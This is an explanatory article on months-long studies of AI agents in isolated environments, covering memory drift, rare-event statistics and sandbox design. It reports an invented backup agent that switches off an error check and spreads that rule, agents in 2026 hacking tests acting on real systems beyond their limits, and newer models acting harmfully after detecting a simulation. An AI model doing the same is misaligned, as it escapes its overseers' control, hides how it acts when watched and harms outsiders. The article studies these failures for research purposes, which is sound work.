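# Longitudinal studies of AI agents in isolated environments: design, findings and limits

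## What a months-long agent study is, and why short tests do not replace it

In a longitudinal deployment study of AI agents, researchers leave agents running for weeks or months in a computing environment with little or no outside contact, and record what the agents do, including things nobody asked for. The term "longitudinal" comes from medicine and the social sciences, where such studies follow the same people for years. Few agent studies so far have been both long and well isolated. Most tests of agents last minutes or hours, so a laboratory can repeat them many times at low cost. Whether many short tests can replace one long study depends on what an agent carries over from one day to the next.

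### What an agent is, and what it keeps

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives much the same definition. At each step, the model outputs a request for an action, such as running a program or sending a message. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and schedule.

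In most such systems, the model stays the same while the agent works, so any difference between the agent's first day and its ninetieth must come from outside the model.

The nearest place is the working text, meaning the instructions, messages and tool results that the model can see at a given moment. This text has a maximum size, and Anthropic notes that models recall details less accurately as it fills. When it grows too long, the scaffold has the model summarize it and continues from the summary, a process engineers call context compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs in the summary, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A summary can lose a detail whose importance only becomes clear later.

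Many agents therefore also have persistent memory, which consists of notes or records that the agent keeps outside the working text and reads after that text is gone. When Anthropic had Claude play Pokémon, the agent kept tallies across thousands of game steps and drew maps of the regions it had explored. After each reset, it read its notes and continued training sessions that lasted hours.

The agent's machine holds more of its past, in files, installed programs and half-finished jobs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep such records, adds permissions, stored credentials, lists of open tasks, and triggers that start an agent working without a request. A saved credential may keep granting access long after its owner meant it to expire. In a group, the other agents also hold part of an agent's history, in what it promised them and what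 they learned from it. An agent can keep all this without running continuously. Ding and colleagues count a coding assistant that someone opens once a week as "always-on" if it remembers how the project works.

In most tests of agents, the scaffold wipes everything after each task. Every task therefore starts from the same state, and a thousand short tests are as informative as a thousand tasks in a row. If the agent keeps its records, its thousandth task starts from whatever the first 999 left behind. A short test that starts with an empty memory then shows only how the agent behaves early on. A tester can start from an old memory instead, but an agent must first have run long enough to produce one.

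### How an early mistake can outlast its cause

In a hypothetical case, an agent runs the nightly backup of a small office network. On day 3 the disk is briefly full, and the backup stops at the step that checks the copy for errors. The agent turns the check off and tries again. By then the disk has room, and the backup finishes. The full disk caused the failure, but the agent writes in its notes that backups fail unless the check is off. From then on it reads the note every evening and follows it. Every backup finishes, because a backup without a check nearly always does.

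By day 40 the log shows almost forty clean runs in a row. The notes have grown long, so the agent condenses them and writes a firmer rule that the log now seems to support, which is to run backups without the check because this is reliable. The condensed notes no longer mention the episode with the disk. A second agent asks how to back up its own files and copies the rule. On day 60 a researcher spots the rule and deletes it, but the log still holds two months of unchecked backups. The next time the agent searches the log for guidance, it writes the same rule again. A two-hour test of this agent with empty notes would have shown it running the check as it should.

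In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, its actions are recorded in memory, and the agent infers the same faulty rule from the record. They let agents build up memory over ten rounds of practice and then tested them on new tasks. On simulated science experiments, the model Llama-4-Scout solved 20.0% of tasks when it could consult raw records of its earlier attempts. When it could also consult the rules it had drawn from those records, it solved 7.2%, less than the 9.4% solved by an agent without memory of earlier tasks. But another model, Gemma-4-31B-it, did somewhat better with the rules on the same tasks (56.3% against 51.7%). Wang and colleagues also found an association between older and newer rules, which is consistent with error reproduction but does not prove it.

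Other experiments support parts of this account. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the performance of AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's path, fell rapidly within 500 executions after noise was added to its starting memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traces errors through the long-term memory of conversational systems and describes them fading and then re-emerging, so a test run while an error has faded could easily miss it.

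Accurate memories can also do harm. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues gave agents stored preferences, such as a user's wish to save money, and then set tasks to which the preferences did not apply. In all eight models tested, the preferences still affected the settings the agents chose for their tools. Settings got worse at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

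Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour during a run that is not explained by a change in its instructions. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory drift" for a different problem, in which the agent's stored knowledge gradually becomes less accurate, for example because the agent keeps summarising its own summaries. The backup agent has both problems, but an agent can keep a false note in memory for months without acting on it.

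All this makes drift over months plausible, but it does not show how common drift is, and neither do the most striking figures in circulation. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success for affected systems, but the projection comes from a simulation, not from observing real agents over months.

### The first simulated towns

The idea of letting a group of agents run on their own with stored memories goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 agents into Smallville, a small simulated game town, for two game days. Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography and stored what it observed, planned and concluded. One of them, Isabella, started out intending to throw a Valentine's Day party. By the end, twelve others had heard about it, and five turned up.

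Some behavior changed gradually even over two days. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion from another agent, and over time she took on the other agents' interests. Some agents that had been eating lunch at the cafe found out about a nearby bar and went there instead. Park and colleagues described their timescale as relatively short and called for observation over a longer period. This was difficult partly because the two-day run alone cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

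In *Project Sid* (2024), the AI company Altera ran larger groups of agents in the video game Minecraft. Groups of 30 agents sorted themselves into farmers, miners, guards and other trades within 20 minutes. An experiment on tax law also took 20 minutes. A run with 50 agents lasted just over four hours, and the largest run that Altera analysed, with 500 agents, lasted two and a half hours. With more than 1,000 agents, the game server was overloaded and agents sporadically stopped responding.

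Two of Altera's results show why it matters when a run stops. When 49 agents spent four hours collecting items, the number of different items levelled off at about 320, a third of all the items in the game, so a longer run would probably have added little. In the 500-agent run, 20 agents acted as priests of a parody religion, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours, so it is unknown where it would have levelled off.

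### Four meanings of "long"

Writers on agents use "long" for at least four quantities. Wall-clock time is the real time from start to finish. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, so agent-hours measure how much behaviour the researchers observed. Simulated time is the time shown on the clock inside the game. Task length is how long a single task takes, and it is largely independent of the other three. An agent can run for six months without doing a task longer than ten minutes.

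Simulated time and real time are often confused. Shaastra's magazine feature *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) gives Smallville's length as 48 hours, but that is game time, and the run took several days of real time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the 15 days of its multi-agent experiment as "real-time" in one passage and as "simulated time" in another. Calendar time can also overstate how long a system ran. The persistent agent system in *Springdrift* (2026) was deployed for 23 days and operated on 19 of them.

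Suppose one agent works two hours each weekday for nine months, and another runs without a break for 15 days. The first runs for about 390 hours in total (195 weekdays × 2 hours), and the second for 360 (15 days × 24 hours).

| Run | Wall-clock time | Agents | Agent-hours | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville (Park and colleagues) | several days | 25 | not reported | 2 days |
| *Project Sid*, 50 agents | just over 4 hours | 50 | about 200 | 12 days |
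| *Project Sid*, 500 agents | 2.5 hours | 500 | 1,250 | about 7.5 days, at the same rate |
| Weekday agent (invented) | 9 months | 1 | 390 | none |
| Continuous agent (invented) | 15 days | 1 | 360 | none |

The two invented agents provide nearly the same amount of observed behaviour, and the 500-agent afternoon in Minecraft provides more than both combined. But the two agents have very different histories. The weekday agent starts work 195 times and, every time after the first, has to rebuild its understanding of the job from its notes. If the working text fills up every three hours, the continuous agent goes through about 120 compactions, while the weekday agent, which stops after two hours, may never go through one. An error introduced by bad summaries would show up in the continuous agent, while one introduced by bad notes would more likely show up in the weekday agent. Only the weekday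 agent runs long enough to encounter a password that expires after 90 days.

A study should therefore report its wall-clock time and its agent-hours separately, along with any breaks and the speed of any simulated clock.

### How the study differs from other tests

A benchmark scores an agent on a fixed set of tasks with known criteria for success. It is the best tool for comparing models on a defined skill. Akkil and colleagues liken such tests to exams, which they say leave no time for small biases to compound or for agents to influence one another.

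In a red-team exercise, people or other models deliberately attack an agent to find out whether it can fail. One successful attack shows that it can, but not how often the same failure would occur in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking the agent.

Monitoring a released product covers months of ordinary days, with real customers and real consequences. But the company changes the model and the prompts whenever the business needs it, and privacy limits what its staff may read. If the agents went wrong in March, the company also can't rerun the month under different conditions to see whether the problem would have happened anyway.

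A longitudinal deployment study is meant to combine the length of monitoring with some of the control of a benchmark. Its agents work in an isolated environment, where researchers block or restrict contact with outside networks, systems and people. Each separate run of that environment, with its own agents, is called a world. Starting several worlds from the same state gives researchers the repeat runs of the same period that monitoring lacks. The software keeps a trace for every agent, which is a time-stamped record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and memory changes. Since no team can read months of traces, a judge model, which is a language model that sorts the recorded behaviour into categories, does much of the labelling. Researchers also log every intervention, which is any change they make during a run, such as a new model, tool or prompt, or a restart. The control makes the study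 less realistic, and an agent may recognize that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness.

Researchers can use the worlds and traces to study whether behaviour changes, provided they have a careful record of the first days for comparison. The time stamps in the traces show when it changes. Finding the share of runs in which it changes is harder, because it requires counting across worlds. Finding the cause is harder still, because it requires worlds that differ in only one respect, or an intervention in some worlds and not in others. Akkil and colleagues also ask whether the first hours or days predict the rest of the run. Where they do, later studies could be much shorter.

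A hypothetical study runs four worlds of ten agents each, continuously for 180 days. All four worlds start with the same model, scaffold, files and instructions. Agents can write to others in their own world but cannot reach another world. The total is 4 × 10 × 180 × 24 = 172,800 agent-hours, or 43,200 per world. That total is more than 400 times what the weekday agent builds up in nine months. But if the backup agent's bad rule arose in one world on day 3 and spread to the other nine agents there, the researchers would have seen it begin only once, even though the traces could hold tens of thousands of agent-hours under that rule.

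## How much observation a claim about rare or slow behaviour needs

Suppose the four worlds of the hypothetical study reach day 180 and no agent has deleted another agent's files. The researchers then have 172,800 agent-hours without a case. How rare they can claim such deletions are depends heavily on whether they count each agent-hour or each world as an independent observation, which gives them either 172,800 observations or four.

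### What a record with no events rules out

The generous count needs two assumptions: the behaviour has the same small chance of occurring in every hour, and what happens in one hour has no bearing on any other. If λ is the rate per agent-hour, the probability of seeing no event in T hours is e^(−λT). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

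e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors apply it to numbers of patients instead of hours. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications. After n such operations, the true risk may still be as high as 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon with 300 operations and no complications can therefore rule out a risk above 1%, but not one of 0.5%.

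For the example study, the limit is 3/172,800, or about 1.7 events per 100,000 agent-hours. Suppose a company runs 100,000 such agents for a 30-day month, or 720 hours each, for a total of 72 million agent-hours. At the limit, the agents would make 1,250 deletions that month, so even the study's best possible result, six months without an event, is compatible with that many.

The 1,250 is an upper limit, and using it as a forecast would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits chosen out of caution can backfire in further calculations, and recommends using the full range of uncertainty and any other knowledge about the event. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If researchers looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour over T hours and found none,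 adding up the 20 separate limits of 3/T would give 60/T. But the limit for all 20 together is still 3/T, because they saw no event of any kind in those T hours.

All of this takes for granted that the researchers would have noticed an event, although a judge model misses some.

### When a whole world counts as one observation

Independence between hours is the weaker of the two assumptions. Once the rule about skipping backup checks has spread through a world, thousands of later hours only repeat it. Clean hours also depend on each other. If the disk happens not to fill up on day 3, a world may run for six months without the rule, and all its clean hours result from that one chance event.

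The strictest approach is to treat each world as a single observation and ask in what share p of worlds the behaviour would appear within 180 days. Four worlds all stay clean with probability (1 − p)^4. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Four clean worlds are thus compatible with a behaviour that would turn up in more than half of all worlds. (The 3/n shortcut would give 75%, which is why it is only good for larger numbers.)

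A best guess at the probability of the behaviour is lower than the limit. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered how far to trust a software development method that has always succeeded so far. Someone who starts with no idea of the method's success rate should, after n successes in n attempts, expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four worlds without the behaviour, that probability is 5/6, so there is about a one-in-six chance that a fifth world would show it.

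Usually the right count lies somewhere between 172,800 and four. Survey statisticians estimate it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. The design effect is approximately the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent observations would be equally informative.

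Each world in the example study has m = 43,200 agent-hours. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 43,199 × 0.01, or about 433, so the 172,800 hours are equivalent to about 400 independent hours. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 7.5 events per 1,000 agent-hours instead of 1.7 per 100,000.

| Correlation ρ between hours in a world | Effective agent-hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 172,800 |
| 0.0001 | about 32,500 |
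| 0.001 | about 3,900 |
| 0.01 | about 400 |
| 0.1 | about 40 |
| 1 | 4 |

For rare events, a correlation of 0.01 between hours in the same world is substantial. If a behaviour occurs in one hour out of 100,000, this correlation means that once it has occurred in a world, any other hour there has about a 1% chance of showing it too, which is a thousand times the usual rate. A bad rule that the agents follow every night would produce a far higher correlation.

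The design effect is a rough guide. Its formula assumes that two hours in a world are equally correlated whether they are adjacent or five months apart, but in a real trace, adjacent hours are more alike. The formula also needs a value for ρ, which researchers can't estimate from the events if they observed none. They can instead estimate ρ from a more common behaviour, or report the limit for several values of ρ, as in the table.

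### More worlds or longer ones

If ρ is 0.01, four worlds can yield at most 4/0.01 = 400 effective hours, however long they run. The example study is already close to that limit. Adding worlds would therefore improve an estimate of how common a behaviour is far more than running the same worlds for more months.

The study uses 7,200 agent-days (4 × 10 × 180), which would also be enough for 24 worlds of ten agents running for 30 days. The table compares the two designs, including their chances of detecting two hypothetical behaviours.

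| | Four worlds, 180 days | 24 worlds, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 172,800 | 172,800 |
| Effective agent-hours at ρ = 0.01 | about 400 | about 2,400 |
| Upper limit on the share of worlds affected, after no events | 53%, by day 180 | 12%, by day 30 |
| Chance of seeing a behaviour that starts by day 30 in 10% of worlds | 34% | 92% |
| Chance of seeing a behaviour that starts on day 90 in 50% of worlds | 94% | 0% |

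The 24 short worlds are much better for finding early accidents such as the full disk, but they can't show anything that begins after day 30, including what an agent does when its password expires on day 90. The 12% limit applies only to the first 30 days, and a report that omits this overstates the result.

A mixed design could run two worlds for 180 days and twelve for 30, again for a total of 7,200 agent-days. If none of the fourteen worlds showed the behaviour by day 30, the limit for that period would be 19%. If neither of the longer-running worlds showed it after that, the limit for the later months would be 78%. Two worlds are too few for a good estimate, but a single late case in either would prove that the behaviour can happen.

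Researchers should therefore choose based on what they expect to go wrong. Short runs lose less if the first days already show where a world is heading, a possibility Akkil and colleagues raise in *Emergence World*. But all 24 worlds would still run the same model in the same scaffold, so even with many worlds, researchers would learn little about how a different model would behave.

### Detecting slow change with a CUSUM chart

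Some behaviour is common from the start and gradually becomes more common. For example, the agents in one world might skip a required check about four times a day at first and six times a day a month later. Chance variation hides the difference on any single day.

A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum", a method from factory quality control) adds up small daily excesses until they become conspicuous. Each day's value is

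S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k)

where x_t is the day's count, μ₀ is the normal daily average, and k is an allowance for chance. An alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Many users set k to half the rise they want to detect. On ordinary days the count is usually below μ₀ + k, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a lasting rise it climbs.

In this invented series, the count averaged μ₀ = 4 over the first 30 days. The researchers want to detect a rise to 6, so k = 1, and they chose h = 8. Each day they add that day's count minus 5 to a running total.

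| Day | Skipped checks | Count minus 5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 32 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 33 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 34 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 35 | 7 | +2 | 3 |
| 36 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 37 | 8 | +3 | 6 |
| 38 | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| 39 | 7 | +2 | 9, alarm |

No day in the series stands out by itself. If the average is still four and the counts vary only by chance, eight or more skipped checks will occur on about one day in 20. The run of slightly high days sets off the alarm. Since the sum was last at zero on day 33, the change probably began around day 34, and the researchers can start reading the traces there.

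Frequent checking produces false alarms. Researchers who ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every day for 180 days should expect nine, even if nothing changed. With the settings above, a CUSUM chart would give a false alarm only about once every 270 days. That is tolerable for one chart, but a study that follows 20 behaviours in each of four worlds has 80 charts, which would produce about 45 false alarms between day 31 and day 180. Raising h from 8 to 12 would cut this to about eight, but would delay detection of a real rise to six by roughly four days. In a six-month study, that delay seems worth accepting.

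Those figures again assume independent days. Agents that spend a week on one difficult job may skip more checks all week, which raises the sum without any lasting change in behaviour. Researchers can test their thresholds on the first month of data but should fix them before looking at the rest. After an intervention, such as a new model, they need a new baseline because the old average no longer describes normal behaviour. An alarm in one world is still evidence from only one case.

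### What reliability engineers proved about testing

CUSUM charts need behaviour frequent enough to count every day. Engineers of flight-control software, by contrast, care about failures that must almost never happen. For civil airliners, Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

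Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

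In their calculation, testing more copies can replace testing each copy for longer, because they assume a constant failure rate. If the rate varied with time, they write, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point of the mission, which would take even more testing. The failure rate of an agent whose memory keeps growing does vary with time.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other side and asked what a period without failures should lead one to expect. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system which has run t₀ hours without failure will run another t hours without failure is

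t₀/(t₀ + t)

A record with no events has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 172,800 agent-hours without an event, the example study would have a 50% chance of another 172,800 without one. A company with 100,000 agents would accumulate that many agent-hours in under two hours. Its chance of a whole month without an event would be about 0.2%, even with a constant event rate and independent hours.

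Stronger claims need strong beliefs based on other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test. They considered other grounds for such a belief, including a good record with similar products and mathematical proofs about the design, and concluded that even together these were not enough to justify it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

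Butler and Finelli show that it is dangerous to replace long observation of a system with a calculation that assumes its parts fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, joint failures should occur about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher, testers could watch for 100 years and most likely see none. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and joint errors were much more common than independence predicts.

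Agent developers face the same temptation when they have one agent check another's work. If both run the same model, they may well share its blind spots, so the developers would have to measure how often both fail on the same task.

Repairs also cause difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The frequent faults had surfaced early, leaving the rare ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except a long run without failures after it. If the researchers in the example study rewrite the agents' prompts on day 100, the clean record from the first 99 days is much weaker evidence about the agents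 they now have.

Butler and Finelli consider measurement possible for moderate reliability, which they define as between one failure per 1,000 hours and one per ten million hours. The example study's limit falls within this range if hours are independent (1.7 per 100,000 hours), but not at ρ = 0.01.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

So far, this section has counted only whether the behaviour occurred in each hour. By that count, an agent that came close to deleting files a hundred times has the same record as one that never came close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method that uses near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

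A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. Even if it is as low as one in a million, researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or compute it directly if the behaviour is one specific output. They do this for perhaps 1,000 queries, then use the highest probabilities to predict how much higher the maximum would be among 100,000 queries.

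Suppose, as an invented example, that the top one in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves as the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the top one in 10,000 reaches 10⁻², and the top one in 100,000 reaches 10⁻¹. A test with 1,000 queries would probably have produced no bad answers, yet the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 will contain a query that produces a bad answer 10% of the time.

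To fit the pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

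They tested this on queries for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

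They also tested the forecasts on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, which the model answered under different system prompts. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when no prompt in the evaluation set has made the model favour the bad option. In those cases the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18.

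The method depends on deployment queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, which may not be true of real users' queries. It also depends on ten data points reflecting the true tail. Jones and colleagues tested it only on deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set, but real deployments can be far larger.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a setting in which forecasts of rare behaviour consistently fail. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and in one example by a factor of more than 60.

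One explanation they give is that the deployment can contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. They built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Extending a line through the scores of ordinary prompts doesn't account for a kind of prompt that isn't among them.

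Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. Another form of training, intended to change the model as little as possible, cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The trained models had at most eight billion parameters. The remedy is awkward for studying an existing agent because the trained model is no longer quite the one the researchers set out to study.

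It is easier to reduce the number of samples needed to measure small probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

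Their results also show that a single answer reveals little about rare behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response answered the query for 1.6% of 313 harmful queries, but over 10,000 samples per query, the model answered 74% of them at least once. Harmless-looking changes in wording also mattered. Paraphrasing one query raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The researchers could still use 30% of a large set of paraphrased queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, but both parts came from the same set.

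Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues studied agents that run for months. To apply their methods, researchers could save an agent's complete state at many moments and sample its next action repeatedly from each one. They could then estimate how likely the agent was to delete files at those moments, even if it never did. But states from the same world share a history, so a thousand states from four worlds would not be a thousand independent queries. States saved during the first 30 days also contain none of the notes that an agent writes on day 120. If those notes lead it to delete files, the test set lacks the rare kind of input that causes the behaviour.

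## Isolating the environment without making it useless

Isolation keeps the example study's four worlds separate, which they must be to count as four, and it keeps the agents from harming anyone outside. It also removes things a deployed agent would have. An office agent that can't send email or look up an error message is fairly safe to leave alone for six months, but researchers would learn little from it about office agents. They therefore have to decide separately how to handle each kind of contact with the outside.

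### What each boundary protects and what it removes

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides isolation into limits on an agent's tools, its access to its host machine, and its network traffic. Over months, an agent also acquires accounts, correspondents and neighbouring agents, which need their own limits.

Blocking the network protects other people's computers from the agents and protects the agents from instructions hidden in web pages. It also makes the environment much less realistic, because so much ordinary work involves looking something up or installing a program. The backup agent that learned to skip its check might have found the true cause of its failure in an online forum, though it might also have found worse advice there.

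Protecting the host computer sacrifices much less of the environment's usefulness. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware but keeps its files and programs separate. The agents ran around the clock, could install software, and in some cases had administrator rights, but they could not reach the researchers' own machines. Such a machine lacks the files, passwords and services that accumulate on a person's own computer. OpenClaw, the open-source agent software in the study, can by default use all of these when it runs on a personal machine.

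Limits on credentials and money protect accounts and budgets. An owner in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, could let an agent read a calendar but not change it. *Emergence World*, the simulated town built by Akkil and colleagues, uses its own currency, "compute credits", which agents can give away or steal without anyone losing real money. But an agent that mismanages this currency never has to deal with a bank refusing a payment or an owner angry about a bill.

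Cutting off agents' contact with people protects strangers from spam and deception. Agents in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, sent unsolicited emails to people who had never heard of it. But isolation can also remove most of the activity. Shapira and colleagues report that humans initiated the majority of their agents' actions, so the same agents would have done far less if left alone. As a compromise, they had twenty AI researchers talk to the agents for two weeks. These volunteers knew they were dealing with AI agents, and many were trying to break them, so they were unlike most customers.

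Contact between agents in the same world is part of what researchers are studying. Blocking contact between worlds protects replication with little loss, although it removes chance encounters with other people's agents. Researchers can restore some of those encounters by running different companies' models in one world, as Akkil and colleagues did.

Calling an environment "isolated" doesn't specify which of its boundaries are closed. Shapira and colleagues describe their set-up as an isolated server environment, which is accurate for the host, but their agents had email accounts and used the chat service Discord. A study should describe the isolation at each boundary separately.

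### From a sealed network to restricted live access

The network boundary allows the most choice. The table lists four designs, from most to least closed.

| Design | What agents can reach | Can researchers repeat the inputs? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside network | Only what the researchers installed | Yes | Nothing new happens unless the researchers arrange it |
| Recorded or imitation internet | Saved pages, or replies invented by a model | Yes, if they save everything | Missing pages, or replies that look fake |
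| Read-only live access | Current pages, without posting or sending | No | Agents see real events but can't take part in them |
| Restricted live access | Approved sites and services, including some that accept messages | No | Agents can harm outsiders and leave things behind |

Even the most isolated environment usually needs one outside connection, because the scaffold has to send text to the company that hosts the model unless the model runs on the researchers' own computers. The guidance for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows only this connection by default in tests of hacking skills, with the access keys kept outside the environment.

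An isolated environment can still be eventful. Akkil and colleagues designed their platform so that researchers can stage phishing attacks, shortages and equipment failures that the agents cannot anticipate. But researchers can only stage events they have thought of, and a study of unexpected behaviour also needs events that nobody planned.

With a recorded internet, software answers each request from a store of saved pages. This works well for a news feed or a technical manual but badly for open-ended searching, because an agent eventually requests a page that nobody saved. An imitation internet fills such gaps by having another model write the replies. Anthropic used this method to test a model deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable scoring. Another model simulated the result of every tool call, so the trained model could attack simulated companies without affecting real ones.

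Agents may behave differently in a simulated environment than in a real one. Anthropic (2026), a later assessment of the company's own security incidents, describes a simulation of one incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, committed a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world. Agents in a six-month study would have far longer to notice that the web pages they read were invented.

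Read-only access to the live web avoids fake pages, but agents can't order a part, ask a question in a forum or reply to a customer. It also lets some information out, since every page request sends some to the server that holds the page. Restricted live access allows some of these actions through approved services. *Agents of Chaos* and *Emergence World* both belong in this last row.

### Why live inputs prevent exact replication

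Akkil and colleagues gave their agents New York weather, news and web access "within sandboxed limits", but they describe the environment as "not a sandbox". They wanted agents to respond to events that no experimenter had scripted. They accept that, as a result, long-run behaviour "cannot be cleanly attributed to any single internal feedback loop".

Suppose the agents in one world start checking their backups more often on day 70, a day after newspapers reported a large data loss at a hospital. The news may have caused the change, or the agents may have been about to do so anyway. To find out, the researchers would restart the world from its saved state on day 69 and leave the story out. With live web access they can't do this properly, because the restarted agents would see today's news and search results. Worlds that run side by side also receive different inputs, since their agents search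 at different times and in different words.

Live software raises the same difficulty. In *Agents of Chaos*, scheduled jobs frequently failed until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February, in the middle of the study, fixed them. If an agent became more active after that date, the cause may be the upgrade rather than a change in the agent.

A recorded feed solves much of this. Software saves every news item and weather report with its time of arrival, then delivers it to each world at the same hour of the same simulated day. The researchers can then rerun day 70 with or without the hospital story. Akkil and colleagues used identical weather and news schedules for the five worlds they compared, and their platform also lets researchers switch off the live signals.

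Runs still differ even when their inputs are identical. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and got different numbers each time, although the broad pattern held. A model's word choices are usually partly random, and one different choice can lead an agent to a different page, perhaps one missing from the store. A recording also can't react to what an agent does, so an agent that writes to a newspaper about an error will never see the correction.

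If all four worlds receive the hospital story from a shared news feed and all four change the next day, the researchers have seen four responses to one event, which is much weaker evidence than four independent changes. They could give two of the worlds a feed from another year to see whether the change depends on the news, but they would then have only two worlds for each feed. With four worlds, a single shared feed seems the better choice, as long as the researchers don't treat a reaction to it as spontaneous drift.

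### The isolation failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents in their tests of hacking skills had acted on real systems outside the intended limits. The tests lasted hours or days. Anthropic points out that such tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, so the rates at which agents crossed the limits are a poor guide to agents that do office work for months. The faults in the set-ups are more relevant, because any study could have them.

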